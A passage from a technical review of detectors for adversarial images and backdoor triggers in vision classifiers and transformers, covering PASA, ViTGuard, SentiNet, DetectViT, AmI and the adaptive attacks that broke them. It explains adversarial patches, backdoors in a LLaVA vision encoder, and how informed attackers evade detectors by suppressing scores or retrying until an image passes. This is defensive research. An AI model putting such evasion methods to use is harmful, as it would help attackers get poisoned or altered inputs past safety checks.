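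The two measurements moved together in the tests, though deep networks needn't behave this way. Noise changed both the scores and the maps more for attacked images than for clean ones on MNIST, but less on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that attacked colour photographs lie far from anything in the training data, where more noise makes little difference. Applying the MNIST rule of flagging images with larger changes to colour photographs would therefore have flagged the wrong ones.

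The method is called unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images. But the noise level was chosen by checking which level detected attacked images best, so the method did use examples of attacks.

The detectors tested included feature squeezing, MagNet (which rebuilds the image with a denoising network and measures the error) and a version of ML-LOO that used only the spread of an integrated-gradients map. The averages below cover fast-gradient, iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks, some with perturbation budgets of up to 64/255.

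| Average AUC | MNIST | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASA (scores and map) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Spread of the map alone | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| MagNet | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On VGG16, the spread of the map alone detected attacks no better than guessing. This is consistent with ML-LOO's results, because ML-LOO used a different map and several layers, and was trained on attacked images. But it suggests that the spread of a single map isn't a dependable signal.

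PASA's averages are also higher than its results at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. At that size on VGG16, its AUC was 0.63 for the fast gradient attack and 0.74 for PGD. At 64/255, a perturbation that many viewers would notice, its AUC was 0.95 for both.

The table may make feature squeezing look worse than it should. Against PGD on the ResNet, its AUC was between 0.13 and 0.25, far below the 0.5 of random guessing, because squeezing changed the predictions of attacked images less than those of clean ones. The score therefore separates the two groups well, but in the wrong direction. Flagging small changes instead of large ones would raise the AUC to between 0.75 and 0.87, still below PASA's 0.83 to 0.98 but much closer. That rule would fail on fast-gradient images, so feature squeezing would need to flag both unusually large and unusually small changes.

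### Comparing attention with a rebuilt image

Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, built a detector for vision transformers that creates its own substitute for the missing original. It hides a random half of the image's patches and fills them in with a network trained only on clean images. It then compares the suspect image $x$ with the rebuilt image $x'$:

$$d(x, x') = \lVert a_l(x) - a_l(x') \rVert_2 .$$

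Here $a_l$ comes from attention rollout up to layer $l$. It lists how much each patch contributes to the class token, an extra token whose final state the model uses to choose a label. The detector flags an image when the distance is large. An otherwise identical version of the detector replaces $a_l$ with the class token's internal values, which aren't a map, so comparing the two versions is a good test of what attention adds.

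Sun and colleagues attacked 12-layer transformers using images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs. The table shows the AUC for a transformer that cuts its input into 16-by-16 patches. The image-statistics method uses brightness patterns in the image and does not use the transformer.

| Data and attack | Attention | Class token | Feature squeezing | Image statistics |
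|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.547 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.755 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.922 | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.688 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, fast gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.999 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.621 | 0.786 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.858 | 0.578 |

Attention was a strong signal in these trials, but it did not consistently outperform the class token. Across three datasets, two patch sizes and seven whole-image attacks, attention had the higher AUC in 22 of 42 comparisons, the class token in 19, and one was a tie. The class token had the higher AUC in all six comparisons on Carlini-Wagner images, perhaps because their smaller changes disturb attention less. Feature squeezing also beat attention on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, and it likewise beat the blended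 maps of Ye and colleagues on the same attack.

Near-perfect detection of the fast gradient attack is weak evidence that saliency and attention maps reveal perturbations, because image statistics alone detected it just as well. The attack changes every pixel by the same amount, which leaves a texture that a program can find without using the maps.

Sun and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on fast-gradient images, which was the last one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but the second for Tiny-ImageNet. An attention map from the second layer leaves out most of the computation that leads to the label, so the detector may well be picking up the perturbation's early effects on the network rather than attention that has ended up on the wrong object.

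*PROTEGO* (2025) also uses the internal workings of vision transformers. It builds on the observations that attention regions differ between attacked and normal images, and that the token used for the prediction gathers information from the whole image. Its detector had an AUC above 0.95 on each of six attacks, but ML-LOO's results show that a detector with an AUC in that range can still have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are acceptable.

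### The trials side by side

Detectors did best on small images and on attacks used in their training. The table gives the range across the whole-image attacks in each trial. For PASA, that range covers only the three attacks tested at 8/255.

| Detector | Data and model | Altered, flagged | Clean, flagged | AUC | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small network | 91–98% | 2–9% | not given | The map without the image; informed attackers |
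| Zhang and colleagues | Ten ImageNet classes, VGG16 | 84–94% | 7–11% | not given | The other 990 classes, including similar-looking ones |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet | 46–96% | 1% | 0.98–1.00 | Images larger than 32 by 32 |
| Yap and colleagues | ImageNet, SqueezeNet | not given | not given | not given | Any detection threshold |
| Ko and Lim | MNIST, small network | not given | not given | 0.96–0.99 | Photographs; informed attackers |
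| Bhusal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | not given | not given | 0.63–0.74 | Clean images that the model got wrong |
| Sun and colleagues, attention only | Tiny-ImageNet, 16-by-16 patches | not given | not given | 0.91–1.00 | Photographs larger than 64 by 64; attacks that failed |

### Clean images that the model gets wrong

Most of these trials used clean images that were too easy, so they don't measure how often the detectors would flag a clean image that the model misclassified. Bhusal and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all started from images that the model had classified correctly. Ye and colleagues also scored their clean images from a baseline of 100%.

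Zhang and colleagues seem to have used whole test sets, including the clean images that the classifier mislabelled. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labelled only 81% of clean images correctly, yet against fast-gradient attacks the detector passed 98% of the clean images. Out of every 100 clean images, about 19 were mislabelled and the detector flagged about 2. Even if both flagged images were mislabelled, the detector passed at least 17 of the 19 mislabelled images.

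That is useful for an examiner, who wants a detector to ignore errors not caused by an attack. But it is hard to reconcile with the premise of Zhang and colleagues that a wrong output always comes with wrong saliency. A detector that had learned to recognise wrong saliency should have flagged most of the 19. It was more likely detecting traces of the perturbation itself, in the image or the map.

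## Detector trials on visible patches and hidden triggers

A map is most likely to reveal an attack confined to one small region. In the earlier linear example, with an average weight of 0.001, shifting every value by 8/255 moved the score by about 4.7. An attacker who can change only a square of 16 by 16 pixels controls 768 values, or about 0.5% of the photograph. Even with no limit on each change, so that every value can cross the whole brightness range, the score moves by at most 768 × 0.001, or about 0.77. To change the label, the patch has to provoke a far stronger response per pixel than ordinary content does. A patch therefore works partly by making the model rely heavily on one region, whereas a perturbation spread over every pixel can succeed without any region standing out.

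A patch that a model relies on heavily won't necessarily be bright on every kind of map, though. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, put patches of this size on ImageNet photographs and computed plain gradient maps for the wrong label. On DeiT-small, a vision transformer, the patch accounted for 2.2% of the map's total brightness, about four times its share of the area. On ResNet50, a convolutional network trained the same way, it accounted for 0.55%, barely more than its share. The brightest pixel fell inside the patch in 9.6% of cases on the transformer and 0.25% on ResNet50, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance.

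This is probably the same problem as with the dog's dark face, since a further small change to a patch that already dominates the prediction may hardly affect the score. Covering the patch or moving it to another picture tests its influence more directly.

### Training a patch to work anywhere

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, trained a patch $p$ to produce a target label $\hat{y}$ in almost any scene:

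$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big].$$

Here $A$ applies a transformation $t$ to the patch, such as a rotation or rescaling, and then pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. Each training step draws new images, locations and transformations at random, and gradient descent adjusts the patch to do well on average across them.

The logarithm penalises patches that work only in some positions. If a patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% in half the positions and 1% in the rest, its average log probability is about −2.3. A patch that gives 50% in every position averages about −0.7, so training favours it.

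Brown and colleagues don't list lighting among their transformations, although an attacker could add random brightness changes in the same way. Their printed patch still worked in a photograph of a table. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. They advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

They also found that a picture of a real toaster of the same size was much less effective than the patch. They suggest that a classifier learns to find the most salient object because it has to pick one label for a scene with several, and that the patch is more salient to it than any real object. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison. *DPatch* (2018) applies the same principle to object detectors. It also argues that patches are more practical because an attacker can rarely make a small change to every pixel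 a camera records.

### How a patch captures attention

In a transformer, one patch can draw the attention of all the others. Suppose an image has 196 patches and their attention logits for some query are all 0, so each patch receives 0.5% of the attention. If an attacker raises one patch's logit to 5, that patch receives 43% of the attention, and at 10 it receives 99%.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how a single patch can do this for every query at once. In trained vision transformers, the query vectors tend to form one cluster and the key vectors another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the query cluster makes it the best match for nearly all the queries. Their attack adds the targeted key's average logit across all layers and heads to the usual loss, then uses PGD to adjust the patch's pixels.

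A 16-by-16 patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 0.1% on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, and from 82.0% to 13.1% on DeiT-B. An ordinary attack with a patch of the same size reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.6% to 49.0%.

They also attacked DETR, the detection transformer from the earlier experiments on attention, using 100 photographs and a 64-by-64 patch that covered less than 0.64% of each. Mean average precision fell from 54.4 to 2.1 on one version and from 53.0 to 21.0 on another. The scoring left out boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so the missed objects were elsewhere in the scene. The patch was in the corner of the image, so an examiner who looked only at the place where DETR missed a pedestrian could overlook it.

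However, a patch can fool a transformer without drawing its attention weights to the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that the gradient through the attention weights is typically about a twentieth the size of the gradient through the values those weights combine, and concluded that ordinary attacks have little or no effect on the weights. An ordinary patch attack still reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%.

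Gu and colleagues published pictures that seem to contradict this. Their attack used an ordinary loss, and attention rollout still shifted towards the patch. Both findings could be right, because their attack ran for 10,000 steps instead of 250 and rollout combines small changes from every layer. Neither paper measures how often a successful ordinary patch attracts attention.

Gu and colleagues also compared adversarial patches with accidental damage. Severe noise, blur and similar corruption in 32 of the 196 patches changed DeiT-small's label for only 1.8% of images, while one adversarial patch changed it for 61.5%. In their examples, rollout gave the damaged patches less weight. A scratched lens or a corrupted block may therefore be less likely than it would seem to look like an attack on an attention map, but the evidence about the maps is again only a few pictures.

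### SentiNet: moving the suspect region to other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used a saliency map to find a suspicious region and then tested what the region could do. Their detector works as follows:

1. Classify the suspect image. Then classify separate segments of it to find other classes that may be present.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keep everything above 15% of the map's maximum.
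3. Subtract the regions that support the other classes. On a face with a trigger beside it, this removes the face and leaves the trigger.
4. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many take on the suspect label.
5. Paste random noise in the same shape onto the clean images and record the model's average confidence.
6. Flag the suspect image if the two results together fall outside a boundary fitted to clean images.

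The noise controls for size. A large patch may change labels simply because it hides the objects underneath, and noise of the same shape would then also lower the model's confidence. If a patch makes the model label 90 out of 100 images "toaster", while noise in its place has little effect, the patch's content must be causing the change.

Chou and colleagues counted detections only among attacks that had fooled the model:

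| Model and attack | Successful attacks | Altered, flagged | Clean, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser, trigger in the corner | 368 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector, yellow flower on a stop sign | 134 | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| VGG-16, one "toaster" patch | 338 | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, two "toaster" patches | 369 | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, printed patch beside a banana | 541 video frames | 93.7% | 9.8% |

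The detector is about 20 times as likely to flag an image with the single "toaster" patch as a clean image, a much higher ratio than with the blended maps on the same network. However, the digital patches covered about a quarter of each image, so they were not hard to find.

SentiNet doesn't depend on the misplaced-map hypothesis, because it uses Grad-CAM only to select candidate regions and flags them based on the pasting test. It can flag a region on the dog itself if pasting that region onto pictures of cars makes the classifier label them "toaster".

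Chou and colleagues tested informed attackers. They trained patches both to fool VGG-16 and to keep Grad-CAM from highlighting them, and at the best balance between the two aims, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. They also could not make a patch in one corner produce a bright area in another. When they changed the whole image, they could reproduce a chosen heatmap almost exactly. They exclude such changes because their attacker controls only an object in front of a camera, but someone who edits an image file could make them.

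SentiNet looks for universal patches, which work on many images, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches made for one image may be a problem. This limit matters more for a single photograph, because an attacker who wants to get one file past a classifier has no reason to make the patch universal. Lovisotto and colleagues, for example, optimised their patches for a fixed position and did not require them to work elsewhere. Such a patch might lose its effect when SentiNet pastes it onto another scene.

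### Smoothing the region, or covering it

Cheng and Wang (2022), in *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, used a saliency map to repair images rather than flag them. They started from an existing method that looks for abrupt brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, which are common in patches, and darkens the pixels where it finds them. It needs no map, but it also damages fur, leaves and other detailed parts of clean pictures. Cheng and Wang therefore restricted it to areas that the classifier's saliency map also highlights:

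$$T(x) = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\, D(x) \odot g(x)\big).$$

Here $g$ measures the brightness changes, $D$ is 1 in the highlighted areas and 0 elsewhere, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $\lambda = 2$, a pixel with brightness 0.8 and $g = 0.3$ drops to 0.32 if the map highlights it and otherwise stays at 0.8.

The test used VGG16 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with patches covering about 1% to 2.2% of the picture. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly at the same strength setting.

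| Method | No patch | 1% patch | 1.7% patch | 2.2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Smoothing without a map | 64.3 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 54.1 |
| Smoothing guided by the map | 68.2 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Smoothing without the map recovers more than fifty points, and the map adds three to four on both clean and attacked images. On Inception v3, the map makes almost no difference. As with the blended maps, most of the benefit comes from disturbing the image.

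Cheng and Wang also trained patches with full knowledge of the defence, and these failed. This may be weak evidence that the defence would stop better attacks, because $D$ comes from a threshold, which gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. They also found that a patch had far fewer abrupt brightness changes if its training started from a picture resembling the target class, which gives attackers an obvious way to weaken the signal the defence relies on most.

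*PatchCleanser* (2021) uses no map. It covers parts of the image with masks arranged so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch of width $p$ and a distance $s$ between neighbouring masks, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as

$$m = p + s - 1 .$$

Suppose a patch is two pixels wide on a strip of ten pixels. If the masks start three pixels apart, each must be four pixels wide. They cover pixels 1 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10, so every pair of neighbouring pixels lies inside at least one mask.

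The classifier labels a copy of the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If a few disagree with the majority, it adds every mask in turn to each disagreeing copy. Suppose a patch has changed "dog" to "toaster". The copy in which a mask hides the patch is labelled "dog" and keeps that label whichever other mask PatchCleanser adds, so "dog" is the final answer. If a disagreeing copy is labelled "toaster", PatchCleanser rejects that label because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores "dog".

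This reasoning holds for any patch up to the assumed size, provided the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls such an image certified. The share of certified test images is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that stays within the assumptions, even by an informed attacker. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label, and notes that larger patches require larger masks and more masks require more checks. With 36 masks, there are 630 different pairs.

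The guarantee is of limited use to an examiner because certifying an image requires the clean version and its true label. It also applies only to the label, so it doesn't show whether anyone altered the image. Predictions under different masks can differ even on a clean photograph, for instance when one mask completely hides a small dog.

### DetectViT: comparing attention heads

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, looked for signs of triggers in the attention heads of vision transformers. They expected a visible patch trigger to draw all the heads to the same place, and a faint trigger spread over the whole image to affect the heads unevenly, with some concentrating on a few patches and others spreading their attention widely.

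For each head $h$ in a layer, let $a_h$ list the shares of attention that the class token gives to each patch, and let $E_h = -\sum_i a_{hi} \log a_{hi}$ be its entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated. With $H$ heads, the two scores are

$$c = \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h<h'} \frac{a_h \cdot a_{h'}}{\lVert a_h\rVert\,\lVert a_{h'}\rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(E_h - \bar{E}\big)^2 ,$$

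where $\bar{E}$ is the average entropy. DetectViT takes the highest value of each score over all layers. An invented example with two heads and four patches shows how they behave:

| Case | Head 1 | Head 2 | Agreement $c$ | Difference in concentration $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
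| Whole-image trigger | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

Huang and colleagues computed both scores on 128 clean photographs from an unrelated collection and set each threshold three standard deviations above the average. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. They tested it on four backdoor attacks, and the table gives the percentage of altered images flagged, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

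| Attack and trigger | Model | Altered / clean images | Agreement alone | Concentration alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT, one patch in the corner | DeiT-T | 458 / 8,686 | 100 / 0.54 | 80.4 / 1.06 | 100 / 1.58 |
| TrojViT, several patches placed for each image | DeiT-S | 500 / 9,500 | 90.4 / 4.22 | 44.2 / 1.76 | 90.8 / 5.94 |
| BadCLIP, one patch in the centre | CLIP | 2,500 / 47,500 | 100 / 0.02 | 89.5 / 0.16 | 100 / 0.17 |
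| BadVision, faint pattern over the whole image | Vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 | 100 / 1,900 | 0 / 0 | 96 / 3.00 | 96 / 3.00 |

Huang and colleagues describe agreement alone as near-perfect on the three patch attacks, which somewhat overstates the result for TrojViT. The 96% rate for BadVision comes from only 100 altered images, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 90% and 98%.

The false-positive rates are less certain than the table shows. If the scores followed a bell curve, as assumed in setting the thresholds, each score would flag fewer than 0.15% of clean images. The actual rates were often much higher, probably because the calibration photographs differed from the test images. For BadVision, the rate ranged from 0.16% to 9.15%, depending on which collection the calibration photographs came from and how many were used. For TrojViT, it reached 20.3% when the thresholds were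 set using 64 pictures of food.

Huang and colleagues tested an informed attacker, who trained the backdoor with a penalty to keep the detection scores low. For BadVision, suppressing the concentration score cut detection from 96% to zero, but also cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 35%. Suppressing both scores lowered the success rate to 11%. BadCLIP also evaded detection almost entirely when the attacker suppressed both scores, but its success rate fell to 14.9%. BadViT never evaded detection, and trying to hide it halved the model's accuracy on clean images. TrojViT's results didn't change because its backdoor lies outside the part of the model that the penalty affects, so they aren't really a test of an informed attacker.

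They conclude that nobody can suppress the signals without destroying the attack. But an undetected attack that still works on 35% of images hasn't been destroyed, and that rate may be enough for someone who can submit many images. The next section covers backdoors that corrupt the map itself.

Both scores ignore position, like the interquartile range in ML-LOO, so DetectViT's success shows that triggers disturb attention but not that they draw it to the wrong place. All the tested models contained a backdoor, and an examiner without the compromised model could not compute the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signals would extend to adversarial examples but don't test any.

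### Cases that weaken the localised signal

Several small patches together can fool a model, as one larger patch can. Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on 95.4% of images with two patches and on all of them with four, which together cover about 2% of the picture. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also lets the attacker use one patch or several. SentiNet's masks covered both "toaster" patches 97.4% of the time, but those were two large copies of a patch that already worked alone. If either of two patches is enough to fool the model, a leave-one-out map can give both a value of zero, as with the dog's two eyes. PatchCleanser's guarantee also fails if no single mask hides all the patches.

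Any test that only checks whether the map highlights the object will miss a patch placed on the object. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, Patch-Fool chooses its location by how much attention that part of the clean image already attracts, so the bright area may hardly move. Cheng and Wang always put their patches in the top right corner to avoid covering the object, so their results don't address this case. In SentiNet's stop sign trials, the flower was on the sign, and the detection rate was SentiNet's lowest, which Chou and colleagues attribute to that model's coarse heatmaps. BadCLIP's patches were in the centre, where they must often have covered the object, but DetectViT still caught all of them.

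The evidence on triggers spread over the whole image is stronger than BadVision's 100 images alone would suggest. Huang and colleagues tested an optimised whole-image trigger on CLIP, and DetectViT flagged 99.1% of altered images and 0.64% of clean ones. For a trigger hidden in the image's low frequencies, the rates were 93.4% and 7.1%. The agreement score almost completely missed a patch trigger designed to keep the model's internal values looking normal, but the concentration score detected it, so a trigger's appearance is a poor guide to which score will reveal it.

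Clean images with one dominant region are the least tested case. SentiNet wrongly flagged 9.8% of video frames showing a banana without a patch and 13.1% of clean stop signs, compared with 4.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of face images, although faces also fill much of the picture. The 610 banana frames all come from one video, so they count as far fewer independent tests.

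A logo could be even harder to tell from an attack. If a model has learned to recognise a brand of van from its logo, pasting the logo onto other pictures may make the model give them the same label, as a patch would. A logo on a plain background might also draw all the attention heads to one place. The heads already agree closely on clean images, with an average peak score of 0.93 for TrojViT's clean images and 0.98 for its altered ones. None of these trials included a set of clean images chosen because a logo or similar mark determined the label, so their false-positive rates don't show how often a detector would mistake such a mark for an attack.

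## Detector trials against attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows the detector looks for an image that gets the wrong label without leaving the signal that the detector relies on. If such images exist within the perturbation budget, a good enough search will find one, so this is a much harder test than a trial against attackers who don't know about the detector.

One successful evasion proves that attackers can evade a detector, but a failed evasion may only mean that the attack was weak. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector based on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The detector runs the same image about 30 times with different parts switched off and flags it if the predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first informed attack, and would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. They then realized that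 their objective was poorly suited to the search and replaced it. The second attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

### Ten detectors and thirteen defences

The dropout detector was one of ten that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017. Another was the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, described at the start of this report. The table covers the other nine. "Digits" are MNIST images and "photographs" are CIFAR-10 images. The size of a change is its average $L_2$ size compared with that needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

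| What the detector uses | Unaware attack | Attack with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A second network that reads the image | Catches 98% on digits | Always succeeds; change about 10% larger |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on photographs, with 28% false positives | Succeeds; change 34% larger, still invisible |
| Principal components of the image | Works on digits, finds no difference on photographs | Succeeds |
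| A classifier that sees only the main components | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | First stage catches 62% on digits, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Finds no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| Closeness to training images in the last inner layer | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Succeeds on digits; change 86% larger and starting to show |
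| Dropout | Catches 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | 98% succeed; change 80% larger on digits, about five times larger on photographs |
| A light blur | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks on digits | Succeeds; change no larger |

None of the ten detectors used a saliency map, but some of the lessons apply to detectors that do. The detector based on principal components found a real difference between clean and altered MNIST digits, but only because the attacks had slightly lightened the border pixels, which are almost always black. Photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared when the detector was tried on them. Ko and Lim tested their map detector only on MNIST digits, so its high scores may be partly due to similar quirks.

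Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. In one test, Carlini and Wagner trained a copy of the extra-class detector on different images and let the attacker practise on it. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same kind of attack needed against an unprotected copy.

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected", Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and consider the one based on dropout the only one they hadn't completely broken. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random, so the attack has to work whichever parts are off. On photographs, this made the attacker's changes five times larger, but they were still invisible. Map detectors that add random noise to the image, such as PASA, might gain some protection in the same way.

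In response to this criticism, designers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether those tests were good enough. It covered thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors and others classifiers built to resist attack. Although almost all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model. They shared the results with the designers, and all but one group, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

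The designers' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the designers had. No single attack would have beaten every defence, and they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. A claim that a detector "withstands adaptive attacks" therefore depends heavily on who attacked it and how hard they tried.

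Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random, but they reported every defence they selected, whatever the outcome. They claim only that the original tests hadn't shown that the underlying techniques worked, not that the techniques are worthless.

One attack that beat many of the detectors could also fool detectors that use maps. The attacker takes a real image from another class and alters the suspect image until an inner layer of the network responds to both in nearly the same way. Suppose an altered photograph of a dog produces the same activations in the last convolutional layer as a real photograph of an ostrich. Grad-CAM uses only those activations and their gradients, so it would produce the same "ostrich" map for both. A detector that compared this map with normal "ostrich" maps would find nothing unusual, although an examiner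 might notice that the bright area didn't fit the dog. In practice the activations, and therefore the maps, would match only approximately.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. It concludes that no current defence offers satisfactory scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness all at once, at least for deployed systems that handle several kinds of input.

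### The dispute over AmI

AmI is a detector for face recognition that relies on explanations of the network, and researchers have disagreed about it since 2018. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, started from an idea close to the misplaced-map hypothesis. If a face looks almost unchanged and the network names the wrong person, they reasoned, the network can't be relying on the eyes, nose and mouth. AmI doesn't draw a map. It looks for the neurons (the network's individual units) that respond to these features:

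1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and note which neurons change most.
2. Put the original nose on other faces and note which neurons change least.
3. Keep the neurons that appear on both lists, then repeat the procedure for each eye and the mouth.
4. Make a second copy of the network in which these neurons respond more strongly and the others more weakly.
5. Flag a photograph if the two copies name different people.

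In tests with 100 altered images per attack, AmI caught 85% to 100% of them, depending on the attack, and 94% on average. It wrongly flagged 9.9% of clean photographs. Feature squeezing caught 55% of altered images and wrongly flagged 23.3% of clean ones. AmI was therefore about 9.5 times as likely to flag an altered image as a clean one, compared with 2.4 times for feature squeezing.

Tao and colleagues also left out the neurons for one facial feature at a time. The detection rate fell only slightly, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the false-positive rate rose to between 18% and 27%, so the detector depended on the exact choice of neurons.

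*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini attacked only the original face recogniser, ignoring AmI, and repeated the attack on each photograph until AmI failed to flag the result. He succeeded with every photograph, after a median of 25 tries, while changing each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit. He reports a detection rate of 0%, which is lower than AmI's false-positive rate.

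The 0% detection rate covers only the last try for each photograph. If every try had the same chance of success, a median of 25 tries would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would have stopped about 97% of single attempts. Carlini's result is therefore compatible with the high detection rates from 2018. AmI still fails as a security measure, because anyone who can run it can keep trying until an image passes. An attacker who didn't know about AmI would have had no reason to retry, and AmI would probably have flagged their image.

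The next challenge concerned AmI's settings. One of them, $\beta$, controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. In the published code, AmI multiplies a neuron's value $x$ by

$$2.15 - e^{-x/\beta} .$$

A neuron with a value of 5 becomes 1.23 times as strong when $\beta$ is 60, and 1.78 times as strong when $\beta$ is 5. Tao and colleagues had given the value as 60, chosen using 100 clean images. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, could not reproduce the published detection rates at that setting. They could match the rates exactly, but only by choosing a different $\beta$ for almost every attack:

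| Attack | Published rate | Rate at $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Printed glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Printed glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative gradient | 90% | 61% | 14 |

An examiner doesn't know which attack someone used, so couldn't choose $\beta$ this way.

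Ma and colleagues then repeated Carlini's attack. At $\beta = 60$, AmI missed the altered images, as he had reported. At $\beta = 5$, it flagged all four of the images they show, and they conclude that AmI, with a different setting, is still effective against his attack. They also object that he counted only images that fooled both copies of the network in the same way.

Neither point shows that AmI can withstand an informed attacker. An attacker needs only one image that works and can discard the failures, so Carlini was right to count the successes. His images had passed AmI at the old setting, and an attacker who knew about the new setting would have selected images that passed at the new one.

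Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, followed this up with counts that make $\beta = 5$ look much worse. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that had fooled the face recogniser, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 attacked images that the recogniser still identified correctly. A successful attack was therefore only 1.09 times as likely to be flagged as a failed one. The 92% comes from failed attacks, so it isn't the false-positive rate for clean photographs, but it suggests that AmI flags nearly everything at this setting.

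These counts need some caution because only 13 of 4,264 images had fooled the original recogniser at $\beta = 60$, and Ma and Ye don't explain why the number rises to 1,320 at the other setting. Changing $\beta$ should affect only the second copy of the network. Ma and Ye also criticise the original study for overlooking false positives, although Tao and colleagues had reported two false-positive rates, including 9.0% on 1,000 photographs from a separate collection.

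Ma and Ye found that AmI's results also depended on the operating system and the machine-learning software. With one combination, AmI failed to flag altered photographs of two people, and with another it flagged altered photographs of the same two people. Ma and Ye show only a few cases, but an examiner who used such a detector would have to record the exact software and check whether the result was the same on other systems.

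Carlini showed that AmI doesn't stop an attacker who can keep trying. The later work showed that AmI's published detection rates depend on matching a setting to the attack. Nobody in the dispute showed that AmI could withstand an attacker who knew the setting in use.

### One image that fools the classifier and the map

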